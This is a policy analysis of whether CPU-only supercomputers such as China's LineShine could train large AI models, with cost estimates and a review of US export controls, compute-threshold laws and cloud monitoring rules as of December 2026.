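*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares LineShine with an accelerator machine of similar size, China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which has about 45,000 accelerators. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them, much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. Zhou and colleagues built a mixture-of-experts version with 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.9 billion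 are active at a time, and trained it on both machines.

| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Processors used | 40,960 CPUs | 45,056 accelerators |
| 32-bit peak per processor (TFLOP/s) | 120.6 | 65.5 |
| 16-bit peak per processor (TFLOP/s) | 241 | 470 |
| Speed during training (exaflop/s) | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Share of 32-bit peak | 24.4% | 35.5% |
| Speed including start-up (exaflop/s) | 1.03 | 0.76 |

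LineShine trained 14% faster than CNIS, despite using fewer processors and reaching a smaller share of their peak speed, mainly because the training used 32-bit numbers. The forces between atoms are derivatives of the predicted energy, so training requires derivatives of derivatives, and Zhou and colleagues found that they needed the extra precision. An LX2 has almost twice the peak speed of one of CNIS's accelerators in 32-bit arithmetic, but only about half in the 16-bit arithmetic that most language models use. In 16-bit training at equal utilisation, CNIS would be about twice as fast as LineShine.

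Including start-up time skews the comparison with CNIS in LineShine's favor. LineShine took about 24 minutes to start and CNIS about 18, but LineShine used larger batches, so its 1,000 steps took about two and a half hours, compared with about 47 minutes on CNIS. Start-up was therefore a smaller share of LineShine's total time. In a run of several weeks, start-up time would hardly matter on either machine unless failures forced frequent restarts.

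In another test, more relevant to language models, Zhou and colleagues kept the batch size fixed while going from one eighth of each machine to all of it. Using eight times as many processors made training only about four times as fast on both LineShine and CNIS, because each processor had less to do between exchanges and its matrices became too small to use the hardware well. When the batch size grew with the number of processors, both machines kept at least 90% of their efficiency.

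Zhou and colleagues fully trained only a 1.1-billion-parameter version of the model. They used the larger versions, including the one with 11.5 billion parameters, to measure speed.

### How long runs of different sizes would take

The next table applies these speeds to four sizes of training run, the two largest of which also appear in AI laws. The first column of results assumes LineShine could sustain 1.54 exaflop/s for the entire run. The server counts are for Amazon's CPU server with AMX at 20% utilisation, and assume that servers lose no speed when working together. The costs use the late-2025 list prices given earlier, and the GPU column assumes H100 servers at 35% utilisation.

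| Training compute | Time on LineShine | CPU servers for a 90-day run | Cost on CPU servers | Cost on GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.8 hours | 29 | $0.6 million | $55,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7.5 days | 2,800 | $59 million | $5.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 75 days | 28,000 | $590 million | $55 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 years | 280,000 | $5.9 billion | $550 million |

A training run of 10^22 FLOP is well within reach of rented CPUs. Twenty-nine servers can share a batch without the network slowing them down much, and many companies could afford the $600,000 cost. A run of 10^24 FLOP would be expensive, but the network would still be just about adequate, since 2,800 servers sharing a batch of 16 million tokens would each process about 5,700 tokens.

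The figures for 10^25 and 10^26 are much too optimistic for ordinary cloud servers. If coordination halved the speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need 57,000 servers and cost $1.2 billion. Plain data parallelism with a normal batch size would lose far more than half the speed. A customer could negotiate a discount on such a large order, but would also have to find a cloud company with that many suitable servers free in one place. The 280,000 servers for the largest run would have about 27 million cores, twice as many as LineShine has.

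The LineShine column is probably optimistic too, for a language model with a normal batch size. No one has published a LineShine run with a model as large as Apertus, which would not fit in one node's memory. Zhang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter version of their own model lost 30% of its efficiency on a fifth of the machine. However, they used 2,200 fewer nodes than LineShine has. At the same efficiency, the full machine would take 68 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

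Electricity would be a minor expense for a government. At 42 megawatts, a 75-day run would use about 76,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $6 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same run on H100s would use about a seventh as much electricity. The larger drawback is that LineShine's other users, who include climate scientists and drug researchers, would have to do without it for two and a half months.

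### LineShine next to the largest AI clusters

Analysts often measure computing power in Nvidia H100 chips, and LineShine's theoretical 16-bit peak equals that of about 11,000. Matching the 1.54 exaflop/s it reached in training would take around 4,500 H100s at 35% utilisation. It would take about 6,700 at the 23% utilisation of one run listed by Zhang and colleagues, in which 6,144 H100s sustained 1.42 exaflop/s. They also list an older cluster of 12,288 A100s that reached 2.17 exaflop/s, so a developer with GPUs that are now six years old could train faster than the world's top-ranked supercomputer.

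The largest AI clusters are far bigger than LineShine. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* reports an estimated peak of 498 exaflop/s for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. That figure is probably for calculations with numbers shorter than 16 bits, because 200,000 H100s would have a 16-bit peak of about 198 exaflop/s. Even at 198 exaflop/s, Colossus has 18 times LineShine's peak. At 35% utilisation, it would do 10^25 FLOP in less than two days and 10^26 FLOP in 17 days.

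xAI planned a second site, Colossus 2, around 550,000 newer GB200 and GB300 chips. Those would have more than 100 times LineShine's 16-bit peak.

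## Chip export controls and the CPUs they cover

China built LineShine from its own processors, but Intel and AMD supply most of the world's server CPUs. The US government can stop both companies from selling to a given country or buyer. Whether the newest CPUs need a licence depends on a performance test that officials wrote with AI accelerators in mind. Most CPUs fall well below its limits. A few Intel models exceed them, or seem to, depending on which clock speed is used in the calculation.

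### How the 3A090 test works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, gave advanced AI chips their own entry, 3A090, in its list of controlled goods in October 2022. The first version looked at a chip's computing speed and at how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower connections, and BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. A year later it rewrote the entry in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The present test uses three properties of a chip:

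- Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's theoretical peak, in trillions of operations per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts.
- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. It catches small, fast chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.
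- The last property is whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. This puts different number formats on the same scale. A chip that works twice as fast when the numbers are half as long has the same TPP either way. The H100, for example, does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

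For data-centre chips, the thresholds are:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | full licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | full licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | notification |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | notification |

In the notification category, the exporter tells BIS about a planned sale and waits up to 25 days to learn whether it may go ahead without a full licence. A chip not meant for data centres needs notification if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Below that, it falls outside the entry. Nvidia designed its H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside both notification bands. In 2025, BIS separately imposed a licence requirement on the H20.

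ECCN 3A090 covers any integrated circuit with a digital processing unit, so being a CPU doesn't exempt a chip. BIS probably did not have CPUs in mind, though, because its explanatory note lists GPUs, TPUs and several other kinds of chip but leaves out general-purpose processors. Those are mentioned in 3A991.p, a much lighter anti-terrorism control. That control starts at only 8 trillion operations per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), and does not in itself require a licence for ordinary sales to China. CSET inferred that BIS either did not intend to control CPUs under 3A090 or expected them to stay below the thresholds for years.

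### Which CPUs exceed the thresholds

In a 2024 study, CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs, against the rule. Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor appeared to need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server CPUs appeared to fall into the notification category.

The four chips in the stricter category had little commercial importance. Tachyum, a start-up, had announced the Prodigy but repeatedly delayed it. Tesla had designed the D1 specifically for AI training, to train its own driving software, which also makes it an unusual CPU. The Xeons mattered more because cloud companies buy them in large numbers.

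CPU makers rarely publish the peak figure that the rule requires, so CSET calculated it from the number of cores, the operations per cycle and the clock speed. The Xeon 8580 has 60 cores, each performing 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle. Only its clock speed is hard to determine, because Intel advertises three: a base speed, a higher speed that all cores can reach together, and a still higher speed for when few cores are active. The table shows the TPP at each speed, with the density based on roughly 1,530 square millimetres of silicon.

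| Clock speed | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 GHz (base) | 1,966 | 1.3 | none under 3A090 |
| 2.3 GHz (power limit in matrix work) | 2,261 | 1.5 | none under 3A090 |
| 2.9 GHz (all cores boosted) | 2,851 | 1.9 | notification |
| 4.0 GHz (highest boost) | 3,932 | 2.6 | notification |

The same chip therefore falls inside or outside the controls depending on which clock speed is used, and BIS had not explained how to choose one. CSET used the all-core boost speed where Intel published one. A technical note to the rule favours a high figure, because it specifies the maximum rate "theoretically possible". CSET still asked BIS for specific guidance on CPUs, since exporters and chip factories would otherwise have to decide for themselves.

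The study also predicted that more CPUs would cross the thresholds as designers improved their matrix units, and Intel's next generation soon did. The Xeon 6980P, launched in September 2024, has 128 cores. At its all-core boost speed of 3.2 GHz, the same calculation gives a TPP of about 6,700, well above the level for a full licence. At its base speed of 2.0 GHz, the TPP is about 4,200, which requires only a notification.

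LineShine's LX2 processor is easier to classify because Dongarra gives its peak speeds directly. It does 241.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 3,860, and its 32-bit and 64-bit speeds give the same TPP. With 8-bit integers, a two-processor node does 1,920 trillion operations per second, or 960 trillion per processor, for a TPP of 7,680. The higher figure counts, and it would put the LX2 in the full-licence category. Dongarra's 8-bit total for the whole machine implies a slightly lower TPP of about 7,100 per processor, which is still far above the 4,800 threshold.

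By this measure the LX2 is more than three times as powerful as the H20, but half as powerful as an H100. China does not need an American licence to install a chip it makes at home. The classification matters if a foreign factory makes the chip with American technology, or if someone wants to export a similar CPU to China.

### Whether to exempt CPUs

CSET did not recommend for or against exempting CPUs, but set out what each choice would cost.

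The main drawback of an exemption comes from running AI models, or inference, rather than training them. Chinese companies use their scarce accelerators for both. If they could buy capable CPUs freely, they could move some inference onto the CPUs and use the freed accelerators to train new models. Alibaba Cloud was already advertising Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for inference, and the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some applications. CSET knew of little AI training on CPUs.

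Moving inference to CPUs could free accelerators for training, but how much training this allows depends on the model. To generate text for a single user, a processor must read the model's weights from memory for every token, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. An H100 has about nine times the bandwidth of a Xeon 8580, so freeing 10,000 H100s could take around 90,000 Xeons if the models were large, though far fewer if the H100s had been running small models that left them half idle. Freeing H20s would help less, because their high memory bandwidth suits them to inference but they have only 15% of the H100's 16-bit computing speed.

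The substitution argument is still a better reason to control CPUs than the risk of direct CPU training. A Chinese company with thousands of spare Xeons would usually get more from them by running small models than by training a large one at a tenfold cost penalty.

Controlling CPUs would reduce American companies' sales. China accounted for 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023, or nearly $15 billion, although that figure covers all of Intel's products. CSET was more concerned that even narrow limits would make Chinese buyers fear losing access to other American processors. They might then move early to CPUs from Loongson, Alibaba's T-Head or Huawei's HiSilicon, which would gain revenue and improve faster. Demand in 2026 suggests that this shift has been slow. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Vera CPU is its side door back into China* reports that Intel has quoted Chinese buyers six-month waits, although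 the Chinese government is pressing companies to buy domestic products.

American companies could keep much of the business by selling weaker versions of their CPUs. CSET expected them to disable the matrix extensions, and Intel did something similar with its 2021 Alder Lake processors. It disabled a set of vector instructions, first by changing the chip's internal code and later by physically altering the chip, which is much harder for a buyer to reverse.

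Removing AMX from the Xeon 8580 would be a fairly good outcome for compute governance. It would cut the chip's TPP at 2.9 GHz from 2,851 to about 356. The chip could still run databases and websites, but training on it would cost roughly 100 times as much as on GPUs. Intel would lose some sales to customers who wanted the CPU for inference, but few others.

CSET also identified two ways in which CPUs are harder to police than accelerators. One is that foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, could miss a powerful CPU. At the time, BIS told them to look out for designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but CPUs lack this memory, apart from a few such as the LX2.

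The other difference is that designers of AI accelerators usually create their own instruction sets (the basic commands that software can give a chip), while CPU designers nearly always license an instruction set or complete cores from Intel, AMD, Arm or a supplier of RISC-V designs. CSET recommended that, if BIS keeps controlling CPUs, it should check that its rules also cover these licences. Otherwise, a Chinese company that could not buy a finished chip might still license what it needed to design one.

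The LX2 shows how difficult this would be. It uses version 9 of the Arm instruction set, which the British company Arm concluded in 2021 was not subject to US export rules. RISC-V is an open standard that anyone can use without a licence, although ready-made cores still come from particular companies.

### The refusal to export Xeons in 2015

The United States blocked CPU sales to Chinese supercomputer centres years before it had any rule on AI chips. In 2013 the National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, with 32,000 Intel Xeon CPUs and 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators. Its builders planned to use newer Intel chips to raise its peak speed to around 100 petaflop/s. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it would need a licence to supply them. Intel applied, and the department refused.

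In February 2015 the department added the university and the supercomputer centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods. It said they were believed to be using two Tianhe machines for nuclear weapons work. Because the restriction applied to the buyers, it covered chips regardless of their performance.

In June 2016 China's Sunway TaihuLight took first place in the TOP500 with 93 petaflop/s, almost three times Tianhe-2's score. According to Dongarra, it had 40,960 nodes, each with a 260-core Chinese processor, and drew 15.3 megawatts. Tianhe-2 also got its upgrade, but with Chinese accelerators instead of the newer Intel ones. The upgraded machine entered the TOP500 in 2018 with 61 petaflop/s, about three years later than originally planned.

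The refusal probably did not cause the TaihuLight project, although people often cite the machine as proof that the refusal backfired. The 16 months after February 2015 were too short to design a new processor and build a 10-million-core machine, and an earlier Sunway supercomputer with Chinese CPUs had been running since 2011. The refusal more plausibly gave Chinese designers additional customers and removed a competitor. It delayed one machine by a few years but did not prevent China from having the world's fastest supercomputer.

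TaihuLight was also less useful than its ranking suggested. It reached only 0.3% of its theoretical peak on HPCG, a test that depends heavily on moving data, because its memory was too slow for its processors. Japan's Fugaku reached 2.8%. LineShine reaches about 1%, so its high-bandwidth memory has only partly fixed this weakness.

### Listed buyers and the supercomputer rule

The Commerce Department later extended the Entity List to Chinese CPU designers:

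- In June 2019 it added the supercomputer maker Sugon and companies linked to Hygon, which designed server CPUs with technology licensed from AMD.
- In April 2021 it added Phytium, a designer of Arm CPUs, two organisations behind the Sunway processors, and the supercomputer centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou.
- In March 2023 it added Loongson, which has its own instruction set, and the server maker Inspur.

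Huawei, including its chip designer HiSilicon, had been on the list since May 2019. Cutting off a licence does little about designs the buyer has already learned to improve. AMD stopped providing new technology to Hygon, but Hygon kept what it already had and developed further CPUs from it, which supports CSET's point about licensed designs.

LineShine is housed at the Shenzhen centre. Hardware development started in 2023, according to Dongarra, two years after the centre was put on the list. Its builders therefore knew from the start that they could not count on buying American CPUs.

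In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* added a rule that exporters need a licence for many kinds of chips and computers, including ordinary CPUs, if they know that the items are going into a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system, with any kind of processor, that has a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

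LineShine has a 64-bit peak of 2.7 exaflop/s, 27 times the limit of 100 petaflop/s, and four of its roughly 90 cabinets would reach that limit. The definition also covers large groups of ordinary servers if they are close enough together. One of Amazon's 96-core servers has a 64-bit peak of about 7 teraflop/s, so around 14,000 of them would reach the limit. At the speeds assumed earlier, those servers could train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days if they lost no speed by working together.

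The supercomputer rule is therefore a better safeguard against very large CPU training runs than 3A090, which applies to each chip separately. A company that bought thousands of CPUs without matrix units, each far below the 3A090 thresholds, could still be building a supercomputer. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows, and a buyer could place many small orders through different dealers. The buyer could also spread the servers through a hall large enough to exceed the volume in the definition. The rule doesn't cover runs that use fewer than a few thousand servers.

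### Whether LineShine shows that the controls have failed

*China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, by Peddie, argues that the controls assumed that cutting off advanced GPUs and interconnects would limit Chinese supercomputing, and that China got around them with domestic CPUs, networking and storage. Peddie attributes the LX2 to Huawei, but its builders have not confirmed this. Peddie also doubted that the machine would reach 2 exaflop/s, but its later TOP500 score showed that it did.

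Peddie's argument is strong for scientific computing. BIS justified the 2022 rule partly by citing China's rapid development of exascale supercomputers, which perform at least 10^18 operations per second, and China now has the top-ranked machine. LineShine is weaker evidence that the controls made China change course, because China had reportedly built two exascale machines with its own processors by 2021, before either the supercomputer rule or 3A090 existed.

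LineShine is still fairly energy-efficient at scientific computing despite the restrictions. Using the power figures in Dongarra's comparison, it does about 52 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt, compared with about 50 billion for the American machine El Capitan. (TOP500 lists a lower power draw for El Capitan, which would put it about 17% ahead.) In the mixed-precision test, which is closer to AI training, LineShine does about 190 billion operations per second per watt and El Capitan about 460 billion. LineShine therefore needs roughly two and a half times as much electricity as El Capitan for work that resembles AI.

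A larger difference is in total computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that export controls are meant to make competition so expensive that improvised alternatives no longer work, and should not be judged as a perfect embargo. It forecasts that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. It also argues that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match its American rivals. It says China could probably already build clusters of 100,000 GPUs.

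LineShine is small by that standard. Even if its operators gave the whole machine to one AI laboratory, that laboratory would have the equivalent of about 11,000 H100s, a ninth of the 100,000-GPU cluster CSIS had in mind. Domestic accelerators, imported chips and smuggled chips all matter more to China's AI developers than LineShine does.

Chips that the US has licensed for export could also supply far more computing power than LineShine. Records released by a House of Representatives committee show that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Even if every chip were only as fast as an H20, together they would have about 12 times LineShine's 16-bit peak. Nobody has established how many arrived. The Next Web wrote in June that China was withholding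 its own approval for Nvidia's H200 and that no Chinese buyer had received one. But a government worried about Chinese AI training would learn more from these chips' delivery records than from LineShine's place in the TOP500.

### How controls on manufacturing affect CPUs

A Chinese CPU with large matrix units needs the same advanced factories as an accelerator. LineShine contains 45,360 processors, each with two compute dies (separate pieces of silicon), or about 90,700 dies in total. If each die measured 600 square millimetres, around 90 would fit on a standard wafer, the disc of silicon from which factories cut chips. The machine would then need about 1,000 wafers if every die worked, or 3,000 if only a third did. The real die size and failure rate are unknown, but a country with even modest advanced production should be able to make enough chips for one machine of this size.

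Matching the 16-bit peak of xAI's Colossus would take about 18 times as many dies as LineShine uses, or 54,000 wafers if a third of the dies worked. At that scale, CPUs would compete with China's accelerators for both factory capacity and memory. Peddie counts eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory on each LX2, so LineShine uses more than 360,000 stacks and a machine 18 times as large would use 6.5 million. The United States has restricted exports of such memory to China since December 2024. A planner who wanted the most AI training from limited wafers and memory would probably choose accelerators, which devote more of their silicon to matrix arithmetic. The limits on China's factories therefore restrict CPU-based training even though they are not specific to CPUs.

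Controls on foreign foundries have also become better suited to CPUs since CSET's study. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the 3A090 thresholds, so foundries following the old warning sign, which was based on that count, could miss them. Customers could also misstate a chip's performance, or have one company make the dies and another combine them into a more powerful product. Foundries could not always detect this, because some contracts prevented them from examining a customer's design.

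BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, foundries must now presume that logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced technology are controlled. They can overcome the presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if the foundry or a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip is within a transistor limit, initially 30 billion. This largely meets CSET's request for a warning sign that does not depend on high-bandwidth memory, although BIS did not present it as a measure on CPUs. A Chinese designer that asks a Taiwanese foundry to make a large server CPU now has to show that the chip is not controlled.

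### The rules in December 2026

The US government changed the export rules twice in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include Nvidia's H200. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for these exports, but now considers each application individually if the exporter meets certain conditions. The conditions include that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, that an independent American laboratory tests it, and that shipments to China do not exceed half of the number sold to American customers.

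Every Xeon discussed here is far below both limits, so if the 6980P does need a full licence, Intel has a realistic chance of getting one, at least for chips it ships from the United States. BIS still presumes refusal when an exporter ships from another country. The January rule also extended individual review to qualifying chips under the supercomputer rule.

The government tightened the controls on 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires licences for controlled chips going to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies, because buyers there might pass chips on. It formally abolished a worldwide licensing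 scheme from January 2025 that the government had never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also left foundries with fewer ways to overcome the presumption about advanced chips, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

Further limits may follow. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress for limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026).

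BIS does not appear to have clarified whether it intends to control CPUs. The uncertainty became more important in June 2026, when Nvidia began offering Vera, its first standalone data-centre CPU, to Chinese customers. The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether Vera needed a licence. One large Chinese cloud company planned to order more than 300 servers for testing, each with two Vera chips. *Nvidia preps to sell its Vera CPUs into China* (James, 2026) reports that these servers would be located overseas.

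Under the text of 3A090, whether Vera is covered depends on its peak speed and chip area, regardless of what Nvidia calls it. A CPU that relies on vector instructions would probably have a TPP in the hundreds, like a Xeon with AMX switched off, and would need no licence under that entry. A later model with large matrix units could easily exceed 4,800. For now, companies that sell such CPUs have to choose a clock speed and do the calculation themselves, without knowing whether BIS will agree.

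## Cloud monitoring and laws that count training operations

Export controls restrict who may buy a chip, but a developer can also rent computing power or train on servers it already owns. Other rules therefore apply to the training run itself or to the cloud company that rents out the servers. Whether they cover a CPU-only run depends on what triggers them.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Does a CPU-only run count? |
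|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 operations | yes |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | yes |
| US order 14110, models (revoked) | more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | yes |
| US order 14110, clusters (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second and a network above 100 Gb/s | only on about 440,000 Amazon CPU servers, and perhaps not then |
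| US remote-access rule of November 2026 | more than 12 million TPP of listed chips | no, unless the CPUs are listed |
| Remote Access Security Act (House bill) | use of an item that Commerce thinks could pose a serious risk | only if Commerce decides so |

### Laws that count operations

The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to be in this category if its training compute, "measured in floating point operations", is greater than 10^25. The article doesn't specify a type of chip, so operations on a CPU count in full.

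California's SB 53 has a higher limit. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer who used both GPUs and CPUs would have to count the operations on both. The law applies as soon as a developer starts a training run it intends to take past the limit. Any such developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

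New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The version legislators passed in June also required a computing cost above $100 million. A run of 10^26 operations would exceed that cost on either kind of hardware.

None of these laws specifies a bit length for the operations it counts. A 16-bit operation on a Xeon counts the same as an 8-bit operation on a GPU, whereas the export rules weight operations by bit length. The EU counts only floating-point operations, while California also counts integer operations, but this makes little difference as long as training depends on floating-point numbers.

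A developer therefore gains no legal exemption by choosing CPUs. By the earlier estimates, a CPU run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $5.9 billion. The EU also has a much lower threshold, since the European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. A CPU run of that size would take about 280 of Amazon's servers for 90 days and cost about $6 million.

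The Commission can also put a model in the stricter class because of its capabilities, even if its training compute is below 10^25 operations. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend this threshold when improvements in algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

These laws are weakest at detection. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers to report their own figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. California has at least made verification part of its yearly review. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

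### The cluster test in the revoked US order

President Biden's executive order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report training runs to the federal government if they used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A mid-sized company could have passed the lower threshold on rented CPUs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

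The order also required reports on large computing clusters, whatever their owners used them for. According to Ansari, the threshold was 10^20 operations per second combined with 100 Gb/s networking. The order counted theoretical capacity, and it counted machines together only if they were in the same data centre.

This test fits accelerators much better than CPUs. About 101,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and at 35% utilisation they could do 10^26 FLOP in about a month. About 440,000 of Amazon's CPU servers would be needed to reach the same capacity. Even LineShine reaches only 11% of that capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, and less than half with 8-bit integers. The 28,000 CPU servers needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP reach about 6% of it.

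The network condition could exclude CPUs altogether. Amazon's CPU server has a 50 Gb/s connection, although the switches between servers are faster. The order did not specify which speed counted. If it was the speed of each server's own connection, no cluster of those servers would have met the condition, however large.

### Rules that count only listed chips

The remote-access rule that BIS brought into force in November 2026 has a much lower capacity limit, but does not cover most CPUs. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies when a data centre gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and a data centre that starts supplying such customers later also needs a licence.

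Only chips in entry 3A090 and computers in the related entry 4A090 count towards the total. At the utilisation assumed earlier, about 5,800 of Amazon's CPU servers would train as fast as 760 H100s and could do 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If their chips fell outside 3A090, as most CPUs do, the servers would add nothing to the 12 million.

The gap exists, but using it would be expensive. Those 90 days would cost about $120 million on the CPU servers, compared with $11 million on H100s. A Chinese company could also rent up to 760 H100s in a data centre without triggering the rule. CPUs would be attractive only for work beyond that limit, and only if the company also had no access to Chinese accelerators.

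The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. Product recommendation was the main test of SLIDE, so some of the CPU training most likely to happen would be exempt even if CPUs counted.

According to the Federal Register, the January 2026 rule on sales to China also requires a buyer of listed chips sold under licence to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. A cloud company that owns only unlisted CPUs has no such duty.

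### Identifying cloud customers

Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where they require a bank to establish who is behind an account. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed applying them to American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. Both would have to run a customer identification program that collects details such as a foreign customer's name, address and means of payment.

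This part of the proposal covers CPUs because it applies to infrastructure as a service, meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choice. The standard example is an ordinary CPU server. The rule began with a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and hackers rarely need GPUs.

The proposal would also require providers to report foreign customers who train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It left the technical definition of such a model to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Until the Secretary set one, Executive Order 14110 supplied a temporary definition that required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster that met the cluster test. A CPU run could therefore exceed the operations threshold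 and still go unreported because its cluster was too slow.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected in its comments that the definition of an infrastructure product had no coherent scope and that the proposal gave too little guidance on what an acceptable identification program was. The first objection is especially relevant to CPUs, since nearly every business that rents a server would be a customer under the rule.

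The proposal appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not final. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 also removed the main basis for requiring reports on AI training, but it left in place the 2021 order behind the identification requirement.

### The Remote Access Security Act

American export law was written for goods that cross a border, and it applies poorly to a customer in one country using a chip in another. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate such use directly. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

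The House version is broad enough to cover CPUs. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of any "item subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", if the Secretary of Commerce decides that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. It has no chip list or minimum speed. But it would only give the Commerce Department the power to regulate remote access, so a CPU run would remain unregulated until officials wrote a rule that covered it.

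Four senators had introduced a narrower *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in December. It would cover only cloud infrastructure services, only items on the Commerce Control List, and only customers tied to China and a few other countries. The item's use must also have "demonstrated a serious risk", for example by training a model that makes it much easier to build biological weapons. Xeons with AMX would probably still count as listed items, because the list includes the light anti-terrorism control that starts at 8 trillion operations per second. The risk requirement is a bigger obstacle, because no publicly known CPU-trained model comes close to meeting it.

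In August 2026 the House bill was still with the Senate's banking committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A milder bill would leave reporting to the cloud companies' judgment. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Its sponsors were concerned with advanced AI chips, and a provider that monitors only those chips would have no reason to report a CPU job.

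### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company learns a good deal about a job without opening the customer's files. To bill correctly, it must record which type of server the customer rented, how many, where and for how long. It also measures network traffic and power draw to keep its data centres running. Ansari rates this monitoring as ready to use now, since providers already collect the data for billing, planning and fraud detection. But each provider sees only its own customers and learns nothing about servers that a company runs itself.

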